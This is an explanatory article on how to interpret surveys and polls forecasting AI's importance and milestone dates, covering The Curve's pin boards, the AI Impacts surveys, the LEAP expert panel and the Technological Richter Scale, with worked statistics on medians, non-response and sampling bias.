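# Polls on how important AI will be and when its milestones will arrive, and how to read them

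## The pin boards at The Curve and the terms needed to read them

Polls about the future of artificial intelligence mostly ask how important AI will be compared with earlier technologies such as electricity, the internet or the printing press, and in what year it will write most code, do the work of remote employees or make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Conference organisers put these questions to whoever attends. Researchers put them to people who publish in the field, as the AI Impacts survey did in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and to standing panels such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. People then quote the result as a single level of importance or a single year, often without the details readers need to interpret it.

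A small, informal poll taken at The Curve in October 2025 is a good introduction to those details. The Curve is an annual AI conference at Lighthaven in Berkeley, California, and its second edition ran from 3 to 5 October. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's announcement, *The Curve 2025* (2025), said the organisers planned for 250 people, up from 220 the year before, with admission by invitation or application only. About 350 came, according to Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, a compilation in the organisers' newsletter. Eli Pariser's *What I Saw Around The Curve* describes the attendees as AI lab leaders and scientists, safety activists, political advisers, lobbyists, journalists and civil society leaders, with an average age in the mid-thirties.

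Over the weekend, attendees could give their views on AI by sticking pins into boards. Anyone walking past could see where others had placed their pins.

### The ranking board and its starter pins

On one board, people placed pins to show where they thought AI belongs on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of inventions by impact from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* explains that the scale is logarithmic, so each level up multiplies the impact rather than adding a fixed amount. People could also place pins between levels.

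Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who attended, published his interpretation of the boards soon afterwards. He reported "dozens of votes" on this board. Most were at 10, level with the rise of the human species, and a handful were at 9. One pin was at a high 8, which he took to be the view of one unimpressed attendee.

The board's organiser replied that the pin at 8 was a starter pin, not a vote. Before anyone voted, the organiser had placed one pin each at 8, 9 and 10 to show people that they could add their own. The pin at 8 and the starter pin at 9 did not represent anyone's opinion. The organiser had guessed that some attendees would rate AI lower, but none chose 8.

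| Position on the scale | Technologies or events at that level | Mowshowitz's reading | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Automobiles, electricity, the internet | One pin, high in the band | No attendee |
| 9 | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press | A handful | The same handful, less one |
| 10 | The rise of the human species | Most pins | Unchanged |
| Beyond that | Something bigger still | A few | Unchanged |

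A starter pin like this is a seed answer, which is an answer the organisers place in public view before anyone has voted. Seed answers are common when people vote in public, because people are often reluctant to go first. If nobody removes them before the count, they add votes that no respondent cast, as happened here. They may also draw later votes towards them, and removing them afterwards doesn't reverse that effect.

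The organiser had also put starter pins on all the other boards, but those marked the opinions of real people, including the organiser. The organiser said the pins at 8 and 9 were the only synthetic data in the exercise, which implies that the starter pin at 10 was someone's real opinion.

Two false pins among dozens barely affect the headline result, but they completely change how the low end of the board should be read. Anyone who had cited the poll as evidence that at least one well-informed attendee expected AI to matter about as much as electricity would have been relying on a pin that wasn't a vote.

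### The other boards

Several boards asked about the course of AI development, and most of their published results are dates for milestones. A milestone is a described achievement for which people give a year or a probability. Mowshowitz, who attended, found the pins hard to read, so he published his own estimate of where the answers to each question centred, and remarked that there was "clearly a clustering effect". Neither Second Thoughts nor Pariser gives a tally by year, so there is no median to quote from the date boards and no measure of how far apart the pins were.

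Estimates like that can be wrong. One line in the list was about how good AI systems' research taste, the knack of choosing which experiments are worth running, would be once they had fully automated AI research. Mowshowitz put the median at roughly the level of today's median AI worker, and readers of his write-up pointed out that the line contained a mistake.

Another board collected hopes and fears in people's own words, and passers-by could add a "+1" to entries they agreed with. "Everyone lives" was the most popular hope. "Loss of control" stood out among the fears, with "everyone dies" and "concentration of power" also near the top. Some entries were more personal, such as the hope that AI would cure the writer's attention deficit disorder. A count of +1s is weaker evidence of opinion than a vote, because an entry from Friday evening has two days to gather support, compared with a few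 hours for one from Sunday, and a fear that nobody thought to write down scores zero however many people hold it.

The question on the last board was whether people worried more about misuse (people doing harm with AI) or misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend). Nearly everyone answered "both". This doesn't show how worried they were, because someone mildly uneasy about each would give the same answer as someone terrified of each.

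The boards have faults, but people can check the pins later, which they can't do with conversations. Impressions of the same weekend differed a good deal, though each of the two here was probably accurate about the conversations behind it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, spent the weekend among people debating timelines and saw wide agreement that AI would come to automate AI research. Mowshowitz mostly avoided those debates and kept meeting people who talked about the future as though this wouldn't happen.

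### Ranking questions and date questions

The boards contain both kinds of question that matter for reading larger polls. In a **ranking question**, respondents choose a place on an ordered scale, such as rating AI an 8, a 9 or a 10. In a **date question**, they estimate when a milestone will arrive, giving either the year by which they think it has a 50% chance of arriving or the probability that it will arrive by a set year.

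How important AI will be and when its milestones will arrive are separate questions. Someone may pin a 10 for importance beside late dates because they think AI will remake civilisation over two centuries. Someone else may expect AI to write nearly all software by next year and still rank it with the internet. So even if most attendees pin a 10, that doesn't show that most expect the milestones soon.

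Ranking questions and date questions also fail in different ways. A ranking question has no deadline and no test, so no event in the near future will prove a pin at 10 wrong. A date question can be checked in principle, but only if everyone agrees on what would count, and people at The Curve didn't always agree. Pariser heard a senior lab official say that AI models already wrote 90% of the code at one of the frontier labs. Another attendee told him that this was "a bit of a canard", since the labs give the models rigid, well-specified jobs and know better than anyone how to tune them for their own needs. Suppose both people had then placed pins on a board that asked when AI will write most code. The official could reasonably have chosen the present year, meaning code at the leading labs, and the sceptic a much later year, meaning code in the world at large. Their pins would be years apart,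 and some of that gap would come from different meanings of "code" rather than different views of AI.

### Median, quartile and spread

The usual summary of a set of answers is the **median**, the middle answer when they are listed in order, with half the answers below it and half above. The **quartiles** are the points one quarter and three quarters of the way through the same list. The middle half of the answers lies between them, and the distance between them, the interquartile range, is the measure of **spread** usually reported with a median.

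Suppose seven people answer a date question with 2027, 2028, 2028, 2030, 2033, 2040 and never. The median is the fourth answer, 2030. The lower quartile is the second, 2028, and the upper quartile is the sixth, 2040. These can be found because "never" counts as later than any year, but the list has no average. If the poll-taker drops the "never" to compute one, the result describes only the people who think the thing will happen.

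Averages are also a problem on a logarithmic ranking. Suppose that each level stands for ten times the impact of the one below. The average of levels 8 and 10 is 9. But if an 8 has one unit of impact, a 10 has a hundred, and their average impact is 50.5 units, which corresponds to a level of about 9.7. Both calculations are correct, but the first averages levels and the second averages impact. The median avoids this choice because the answers fall in the same order either way.

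The median is also hard to shift, as the starter pins show. Nobody published an exact count, so this example assumes 40 pins that fit Mowshowitz's description: one at 8, five at 9, thirty-one at 10 and three beyond. The median and both quartiles are 10, and they stay at 10 after removing the two starter pins, which were placeholders at 8 and 9. The removal raises the lowest answer from 8 to 9 and reduces the share of pins below 10 from 15% to about 11%.

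So the middle of an informal poll is more reliable than its extremes. The lowest and highest answers are often the most interesting to quote, but each may reflect only one person's view, or nobody's. A few bad pins usually don't move the median much, but the median doesn't correct for a skew in all the answers caused by who was in the room.

### Doubt within one person, disagreement between people

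A pin marks one point, but the person who placed it has a range of possibilities in mind. Mowshowitz treated the pins as median predictions and added that the full range of what people thought possible would be wider than the spread of the pins. Forgetting this leads to the most common misreading of polls like this one.

Suppose an attendee gives a 70% chance that AI turns out to be a 10, a 20% chance of a 9 and a 10% chance of an 8. This person's median is 10, so the pin goes in at 10. If every attendee thought the same, all the pins would be at 10, even though everyone saw a 10% chance of an 8. An attendee whose median is 10 could even see a 49% chance that AI falls short of 10.

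The tight column on the ranking board is therefore evidence that people agreed, but it doesn't show whether they were sure. Mowshowitz's own forecast, which he drew from the board, was a default of 10, a decent chance of "only" a 9, and some chance that AI disappoints and ends up merely as big as the internet. The correction removed the one pin that seemed to illustrate this last possibility. That doesn't make the possibility less likely, because a count of pins doesn't measure the probability anyone assigns to it.

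There is a standard way to put this for any quantity that people give as a number. Ask each person for a full set of probabilities, then pool them by averaging across people. The variance of the pooled forecast (variance being a measure of how widely a set of values is scattered) splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

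The first part is each person's own doubt, and the second is disagreement between people. A pin board gives a rough picture of only the second. People who are all unsure in the same way will place their pins close together and look confident as a group, while people who are each certain of a different answer will spread their pins out and look unsure.

The middle pin can also differ from what the group believes overall. Suppose three people's median dates for a milestone are 2028, 2030 and 2050, so the middle pin is 2030. If asked how likely the milestone is by 2030, the same three might answer 60%, 50% and 10%. Averaging these answers gives a pooled forecast of 40%. By that forecast the milestone probably won't arrive by 2030, even though a headline would report 2030 as the group's expectation.

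Better polls avoid this problem by asking each person for more than one number, such as the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Readers of such a poll should look for two spreads, the typical respondent's own range and the differences between respondents, and should be wary of an error bar that isn't labelled as one or the other.

It also helps to check whether respondents knew what they were marking, because some people asked for "your answer" will give their median and others the outcome they think most likely. For dates, these can be far apart. Someone might think 2029 the most likely single year for a milestone but give it less than an even chance of arriving before 2035, because the later years, though each less likely, add up to more than half the probability.

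### Attendee polls, surveys of researchers and expert panels

What a change in poll results can mean depends on who was asked and how often. The boards at The Curve were an **attendee poll**, a poll of whoever at an event chose to answer, with no sample drawn in advance. This kind of poll is cheap and quick, and it can reach people who would ignore an emailed questionnaire. But there is no list of the people who should have answered, so nobody can calculate a response rate or tell how the people who placed pins differed from those who didn't, who were a much larger group on at least the ranking board. The event was also aimed at people with particular views. The organisers' announcement listed what all the attendees would have in common, and the first item was that they expect AI to be a transformative technology.

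A **survey of published researchers**, such as the AI Impacts survey, starts from a list of authors at the leading AI venues. Its organizers know how many people they invited and how many replied, and they can compare the two groups. But when they repeat the survey years later, the respondents are largely different people, so the median can move without anyone changing their mind. If five respondents to the first survey expect a milestone in 2030 and five expect it in 2050, the median is 2040, halfway between the two middle answers. If seven people who expect 2030 and three who expect 2050 reply to the next survey, the median is 2030.

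An **expert panel** is a fixed group of recruited experts who answer repeatedly, largely to deal with this problem. If the same people are asked in June and again in December, and the median falls, some of them have changed their minds. LEAP works this way. The drawbacks are that panels are much smaller than big surveys, members drop out, and somebody has to decide who counts as an expert.

The Curve shows how much information is lost when the same people aren't surveyed each time. In October 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that many of the people with the most aggressive timelines had pushed them back over the year. At that year's conference, Pariser found a general sense that recursive self-improvement, in which automated AI researchers build better AI researchers, was still some time off, "possibly just a few years, possibly much longer". A year later, Pariser (2026) reports in *What I saw around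 the Curve, 2026*, timelines felt uncomfortably short. One panel opened with a scenario in which AI agents write most of the code early in 2027 and set the research agenda by the end of that year, and most of the people he spoke with seemed to accept it.

Pariser observed both conferences, twelve months apart, and the change he describes is probably real, since a lot had happened in AI in between. But the organisers select attendees anew each year, and the page for the later conference, the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, again lists the expectation of transformative AI as something attendees share. Pariser's evidence comes from talks, panels and conversations, which can't be compared numerically with a board of pins. We therefore don't know how large the shift was or how much of it came from changes in who attended.

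### An order for checking a poll

The checks work best in a fixed order, because a mistake in an early one spoils the later ones. The first is how many raw answers there are and whether respondents gave all of them. On the ranking board, this check alone removes the only 8. The second is the exact question, including whether it asked for a rank, a year or a probability, and what it told people to mark. The third is who answered and who could have answered but didn't.

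Only then can a reader usefully ask what a 10 stands for on this scale, what would count as the milestone happening, and whether a quoted range describes respondents' doubt or disagreement among them. The next thing to check is the wording, since the same people may give quite different years if the question is asked in another form. After that, it helps to check whether respondents could see one another's answers, because forty pins that followed the first three carry less information than forty answers given privately.

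Comparing the forecasts with events comes last, though most readers want to start there. A forecast of when AI will write most code can't be judged right or wrong until it's clear whose code the question refers to.

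## Find out who answered

A headline that begins "AI experts expect" leaves out how those experts were selected. Someone first decides who is eligible by drawing up a guest list or a mailing list. Only some of the people on it come to the event or open the email, and only some of those choose to answer.

Each step can let through more people of one opinion than another, and the effects multiply. Suppose a field is evenly split between enthusiasts and sceptics, and enthusiasts are 1.5 times as likely as sceptics to get through each step. After three steps there are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, enthusiasts for every sceptic, so the poll comes out 77–23 even if everyone answers honestly.

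### Eligibility, attendance and response at The Curve

The Curve's guest selection favoured people who think AI matters. The organiser, the Golden Gate Institute for AI, wanted attendees who expected AI to be transformative and "are working to shape its trajectory". That leaves out anyone who decided AI was overrated and went to work on something else. Within those limits, the organisers looked for disagreement. Their *Past editions* guest list, which combines 2024 and 2025, includes Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the hype around large language models, and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. So attendees probably disagreed a lot about what to do about AI and much less about whether it was important.

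Attending took a weekend and required a ticket and, for many people, a flight to California. Individual tickets for the 2026 conference cost $450 to $1,200 depending on when they were bought, though the Golden Gate Institute for AI offered discounts and occasional travel support. People who think AI is roughly as important as the spreadsheet have less reason to attend.

The last step, response, removed the most people. About 350 people attended, but only dozens placed a pin on the ranking board. Some may never have walked past the board, and others may have had no view or not wanted to share one. Nobody recorded who placed the pins, so we can't check whether lab staff pinned more often than journalists, or whether anyone pinned twice.

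### Why nobody chose the level of electricity

Several sessions at The Curve treated AI as an ordinary technology. They covered economic projections, jobs, privacy or the health of democracy, and assumed that little else about the world would change. Yet once the organiser had disowned the starter pin at 8, no attendee rated AI at the level of electricity and the internet. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right.

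One explanation is that some attendees would have chosen 8 but didn't pin an answer to the board. This is plausible because most attendees didn't pin one.

A session's topic is also a poor guide to what its speakers believe. An economist who privately thinks AI will eventually matter more than agriculture can still spend an hour on how it might affect wages over five years, because it's easier to say something useful about the short-term question.

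People who call AI a normal technology may also rank it higher than the label suggests. Pariser watched a discussion in which Kapoor and the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, agreed that the size of the coding tasks AI can carry out alone might quadruple within a year. Pariser came away thinking that people often take the normal-technology view to predict slower progress than its authors expect. A person who thinks AI will spread slowly could still pin a 9, because the board set no deadline. This is only a partial explanation, though, because Kapoor's essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so someone who accepts its argument would naturally pin an 8.

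Chance could also have left the level empty. If 10 of the 350 attendees would have chosen an 8, and 50 attendees picked at random placed pins, the probability that none of the 10 was among them is about 21%. With 20 such attendees it falls to about 4%, and with 30 it is below 1%. These probabilities would be higher if sceptics were less willing than others to place a pin.

Finally, the pins were public, so anyone inclined towards 8 had to place a pin well away from a thick column at 10, perhaps with colleagues watching.

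The empty level is therefore decent evidence that this view was uncommon at The Curve, but only weak evidence that nobody there held it. Handing every attendee a paper poll at dinner would have shown whether anyone did.

### How far the missing answers could move a result

You can calculate the most that non-response could have changed a poll's result. As an illustration, suppose 50 of 350 attendees place a pin, and 48 of those 50 (96%) choose 9 or above.

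Without some assumption about the 300 people who didn't pin, the share of all attendees who would choose 9 or above could be anywhere from 14% to 99%. It is 14% (48 out of 350) if all 300 would have chosen 8 or below, and 99% (348 out of 350) if all 300 would have chosen 9 or above.

The general formula is:

share among everyone = r × p + (1 − r) × q

Here r is the response rate, p is the share among people who answered and q is the share among people who didn't. We know r and p from the poll, but q could be anything from 0 to 1. The gap between the lowest and highest possible results is always 1 − r, or 86 percentage points in this example.

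This range is much wider than a margin of error, which covers only chance variation from random sampling. If the 50 people were a random sample from a very large crowd, the usual 95% interval would run from about 87% to 99%. Collecting more answers narrows that interval, but it narrows the 14–99% range only if the response rate goes up.

The 14% end is implausible because it would require 300 people, admitted partly because they expect AI to be transformative, to rank it no higher than the internet. A more useful test is how different the silent attendees would need to be to overturn a conclusion. A majority of all 350 attendees is 176 people. On the board, 48 people chose 9 or above, so another 128 would have to come from the 300 who didn't pin, which is 43% of them. It is therefore fairly safe to say that most attendees would choose 9 or above, but saying that nearly all would requires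 assuming that the silent 300 are much like the 50 who pinned.

The calculation covers only the people in the building, not AI researchers in general, because eligibility and attendance had already limited who could answer before the first pin went in.

### How the venue changes the answer

Organisers have long polled attendees at AI conferences. The old results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the answers depend on which conference was polled.

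The AI@50 conference in 2006 marked 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. A seven-question poll there asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% of respondents said it would take more than 50 years, 41% said "never", and the remaining 18% expected it sooner.

This result is weak evidence that experts were pessimistic in 2006. AI Impacts couldn't establish how many people took part, and it passes on a warning from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that many respondents were probably college students. He also thought some might have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. A person could think machines will never be conscious and still expect them to do every job.

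Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability). Most of them expected human-level AI within a few decades. In January 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom collected 35 responses at the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2050.

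These three polls may differ because people who attend a conference on building general AI are more likely to think somebody can build it. That explanation is simpler than the field changing its mind between 2006 and 2011. The questions also differed, so the polls can't show how much of the gap came from the venue.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom made a cleaner comparison in 2012 and 2013 by putting the same questions to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended one on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The table gives each group's median year for a 50% chance of a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

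| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| General AI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All four together | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The combined median is 2040, the same as for the general AI group and eight to ten years earlier than for the other groups. The general AI group was the most likely to reply, making up 20% of the people invited and 42% of those who answered. Quoting the combined year as the view of AI experts therefore gives about double weight to the people with the earliest dates.

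Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, among the people Müller and Bostrom surveyed, those who worked on theoretical AI were both more likely to respond and more concerned about AI's negative effects.

Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the same thing within a single project. In the summer of 2018, they polled attendees at two large general conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at a smaller joint conference on human-level AI. The conference a person attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast, and people at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates with less uncertainty.

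### Founders, investors and lunch guests

Conference polls are still common, and they now reach people with money at stake. The journalist Alex Heath (2025) reported in *What insiders really think about the AI race* that more than 300 people answered an anonymous survey at the Cerebral Valley Summit in San Francisco in November 2025, where the organisers showed the results on stage. A fuller copy of his column, *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey*, lists AI company founders as the largest group of respondents, followed by investors, then others in the industry, such as product leaders and engineers, and members of the media.

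Anonymity removes one weakness of the pin boards, because nobody had to disagree with the room in public, but it doesn't change who answered. The opening questions were about OpenAI's annualised revenue and Nvidia's market value at the end of 2026, and the median answers were $30 billion and $6 trillion. Founders and investors are well informed about these things, but many also own companies or shares whose value depends on the answers, and they may have chosen their work because they were already optimistic.

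Retellings of a poll can simplify the description of who answered. An account on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC described the respondents as "AI founders and investors", leaving out the engineers and journalists, and gave 2030 as the group's date for artificial general intelligence. A reader who saw the date only there would think it came from a narrower group than it did.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, ran an even lighter poll. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a lunch where about 100 invited guests answered live on an audience-response app. They said how they felt about AI's future and its impact on humanity, how their outlook had changed over the past year, and which single word summed it up.

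The method suits the stated aim of capturing the participants' mood, but it would be a poor basis for claims about how opinion is moving. People asked at one lunch how their outlook has changed have to remember what they thought a year earlier, and people often remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were.

### Authors on a mailing list

Surveys of researchers and expert panels start instead from a list of people who could be asked, which statisticians call a **sampling frame**.

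The 2023 AI Impacts survey is the largest example. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, started with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded.

By the worst-case calculation, this is hardly better than the illustrative pin board. Of those who responded, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, the share among everyone with a working address could be anywhere from about 10% to 95%. The range is almost as wide as the pin board's, despite more than fifty times as many answers, because the response rates are nearly the same.

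The survey is more trustworthy because its organisers tried to limit bias and looked for it. They kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't attract or put off people with strong feelings about AI risk. In a pilot, they offered 5% of the addresses $50, or the same sum for charity, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. Such a reward helps limit bias because it brings in people who care more about $50 than about the subject.

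Grace and colleagues then looked for signs that respondents differed from non-respondents, both for the survey as a whole and on some individual questions. They found nothing that would change the results by much. They also point out that a 15% response rate is ordinary for this kind of survey, since one review led them to expect about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. That supports how they ran the survey, but it isn't evidence that the 85% who didn't answer agree with those who did. The comparison with non-respondents is better evidence, though it can detect only differences in what the organisers knew about both groups, such as where and how much they had published.

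Those differences can affect the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues report that people who responded to the 2016 round of the survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who didn't, and that such people were more optimistic about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. The headline year therefore depends partly on which countries the people invited to take the survey come from.

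The total of 2,778 also overstates how many people answered any one question. To keep the survey short, the organisers gave each person a random selection of the questions. A typical question about a single task, such as folding laundry, got about 250 answers, while 1,714 people answered the question about machines outperforming people at everything. Because the selection was random, the smaller samples make the results noisier but don't bias them.

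A list of published authors leaves out people who build AI systems but don't publish, including many engineers at the leading companies, who may know about systems that outsiders haven't seen. It also leaves out nearly everyone who studies how businesses adopt technology. This list also excludes anyone who entered the field after 2022.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, used a broader set of conferences for a survey it published in April 2025. It questioned 1,013 US-based experts who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI-related conferences in 2023 and 2024, and put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

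Part of that gap probably reflects what experts know. But people who think a technology will do harm are less likely to make a career of it, so the experts had partly selected themselves by their views on the question Pew asked. The survey left out researchers outside the United States, a serious omission given how many work in China and Europe. Murphy and colleagues also caution that Pew asked for opinions about AI's impact, not forecasts that anyone could later check.

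### The people on the LEAP panel

The organisers of LEAP wanted to survey the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues drew up separate lists of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and people in AI policy, using sources such as citation counts, conference papers, contributions to leading models and the staff lists of research institutes. The initial lists held 1,773 people. Too few took part, so the organisers expanded the lists to 4,013 people.

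| Group | People in the full frame | Completed at least one survey | Share taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The full panel had 339 experts over its first three surveys. The others presumably came from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI and from recommendations by people already invited. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each monthly survey, in return for about $167.

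The 7% participation rate is lower than that of the AI Impacts survey or the illustrative pin board, which isn't surprising when people are asked for most of an hour every month. Participation also varied by field, with policy people three times as likely to join as people in industry. People at top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. Ties to effective altruism were twice as common among respondents (28%) as among invitees (14%). Many members of this movement, which is concerned with using resources to do the most good, worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

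LEAP's organisers could see these imbalances because they had a frame, and they corrected for them by **raking**, the standard method in opinion polling. The analyst gives each respondent a weight, adjusts the weights until the sample matches the frame on one characteristic, then does the same for the next, and repeats the cycle until all the characteristics match closely. To match the frame on effective altruism alone, each affiliated respondent would get a weight of 0.5 and everyone else about 1.2. The organisers also raked on age, experience, gender, continent, education and lab employment, and gave the four fields equal weight. These adjustments hardly changed their main results.

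That is reassuring about the characteristics they measured, but weighting can't correct for differences between participants and nonparticipants who share those characteristics. Doubling the weight of the lab employees who took part gives the labs their proper share of the total, but it assumes that employees with time for a monthly survey have the same views as colleagues without it. If the busiest researchers see the fastest progress and are too busy to take part, weighting can't make up for their missing answers.

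Panels also lose members. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds and by 4% between the second and third. A reader comparing two rounds should check that the figures cover the same people. Otherwise, some of the difference may come from turnover, which panels are meant to prevent.

Two other groups answer the same questions. One consists of 60 **superforecasters**, people with a record of top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organisers had invited 67, so non-response is a minor worry. The other group is 1,400 members of the American public, weighted to match the population on traits such as age, income and party. The organisers made extra efforts to recruit older Republicans and people whose education ended with high school. But most of the group had already taken part in demanding research projects lasting several weeks,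 so even after weighting they are likely to be more patient and more interested in forecasting than the average American.

LEAP's sampling frames are the broadest of the three surveys, but they still favour prominent people. Well-cited professors and think-tank researchers have a good chance of being listed, while a nurse or accountant who uses AI all day can be included only as a member of the public. Sixty percent of the target group is in North America.

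### Whether experts on AI are experts on its future

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would consist of people who don't forecast for a living. Building models teaches them what current methods can do and where those methods fail, but predicting when AI will do most office work also requires judgements about costs, regulation and how quickly firms change their habits. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often forecast badly in their own subjects.

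Their own data give some reason for caution. Respondents disagreed so widely on many questions that most of them can't be close to the truth. The group's average may still be accurate, because individual errors can cancel out, but only to the extent that they differ from person to person. If respondents share a bias, the average will have it too, and inviting people selectively can easily produce a group that shares one.

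Asking people with proven forecasting skill instead brings its own selection problems. Most superforecasters earned the title on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon, and their skill may not carry over to a technology with few precedents. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes 33 superforecasters who in 2022 gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2048. They lacked expertise in AI, and some of their predictions about computing power for training had already turned out wrong. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, put the chance at about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which explains some of the difference, but forecasters with strong records can clearly still give very different answers.

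Open forecasting sites have the same problem. Anyone can enter a prediction on Metaculus, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who forecast AI there are unusually interested in it.

LEAP offers the most direct comparison because its groups answered the same questions. Superforecasters largely agreed with experts but expected slightly less progress. Differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy people were small and rarely statistically significant. The public differed more. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

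On LEAP's questions, then, whether a poll includes experts matters more than which kind it includes. Experts and superforecasters can agree and both be wrong, since they may have read the same reports and missed the same developments. Murphy and colleagues plan to score each person's forecasts as the outcomes become known, and to check whether people who do well on short-term questions also have different views about the long term. The scores would give readers a reason to trust particular forecasters regardless of their job titles.

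## Read the ranking of AI against electricity, the internet and the printing press

Most people who placed pins at The Curve put AI at level 10 of the Technological Richter Scale. When LEAP's organisers asked their panel of experts about AI in 2040, the experts most often chose level 8 as the most likely. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below, level 10 has a hundred times the impact of level 8. The two groups consisted of different people and answered different questions. The scale also leaves a lot for each person to decide, including what counts as impact, when to measure it and how big the step from one level to the next is.

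### Silver's levels and his two factors of ten

Nate Silver named his scale after the one Charles Richter created for earthquakes in 1935, and borrowed two features from it. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* quotes him as saying that each step up means ten times the impact and about a tenth as many inventions. The lower levels run from a passing thought in the shower to a product that matters within its category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wiper. The table covers the levels above those. It lists both Silver's and LEAP's versions, because LEAP's organisers shortened the definitions and changed some of the examples.

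| Level | Silver's description | Silver's examples | LEAP's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A contender for technology of the year, with some effects outside its own field | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) | The VCR |
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on daily life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Automobiles, electricity, the internet | Electricity, automobiles |
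| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press and, arguably, nuclear weapons | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet as well as for humanity | Humans becoming the dominant species; AI taking that position from them | The rise of humans |

The labels imply the rarity rule. If one invention a year earns a 6, one a decade a 7, one a century an 8 and one a millennium a 9, each level is ten times rarer than the last. Silver also says you can count the 9s on one or two hands. If there have been at most ten, the rule implies at most about a hundred 8s and about one 10, which matches the single past event he rates a 10.

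A single whole number covers a wide range. On a tenfold scale, an 8.9 has about eight times the impact of an 8.0.

### Arguments about the examples and the top level

Zvi Mowshowitz, whose post quotes these definitions, disagrees with several of the placings. He thinks credit cards could plausibly be an 8, and he objects to Silver ranking blockchain as a 7, above the microwave oven. To check his view, he ran Twitter polls asking people to choose between pairs of technologies. Blockchain lost heavily to various 6s, microwave ovens lost to established 7s, and electricity beat the internet, automobiles and air conditioning.

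Votes like these can rank technologies, but they don't show how much more important one is than another. Electricity would beat the internet whether it mattered twice as much or nine times as much.

A bigger problem is at the top of the scale, where level 10 has to cover everything that outranks agriculture, from AI that remakes civilisation while people stay in charge to AI that replaces them. Mowshowitz raised the idea of condensing the lower levels to make room, and said AI smarter than humans could be called an 11 because it would change the future of the universe, not only of Earth. The few people at The Curve who pinned AI beyond 10 may have had something similar in mind.

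Silver's definition of a 10 also explicitly includes AI taking control from humans. Someone who gives AI a 10 on his definition may therefore be predicting that humans will lose control, which is a different claim from saying that AI is a more important invention than the wheel. LEAP's shorter definition leaves out AI taking control and gives only the rise of humans as an example.

People who rank AI highly don't necessarily expect it to be good, either. Silver and Mowshowitz agree that a 10 would turn out either very well or very badly. Silver's chart gives the two outcomes equal odds, and Mowshowitz thinks the good one is less likely than that. In LEAP's 2026 results, superforecasters expected slightly less impact from AI than experts did, but 69.8% of them thought its effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

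### How LEAP asked the question

Murphy and colleagues reproduce the wording of LEAP's question about the end of 2040, which asked for "the probability that AI will fall in each of the following TRS levels" and listed levels 5 to 10. So each person divided 100% among six levels. They didn't choose a single level, as people did with their pins, or estimate what share of the panel would choose each one. It is easy to confuse this question with the one before it in the same survey, which did ask for shares of the panel.

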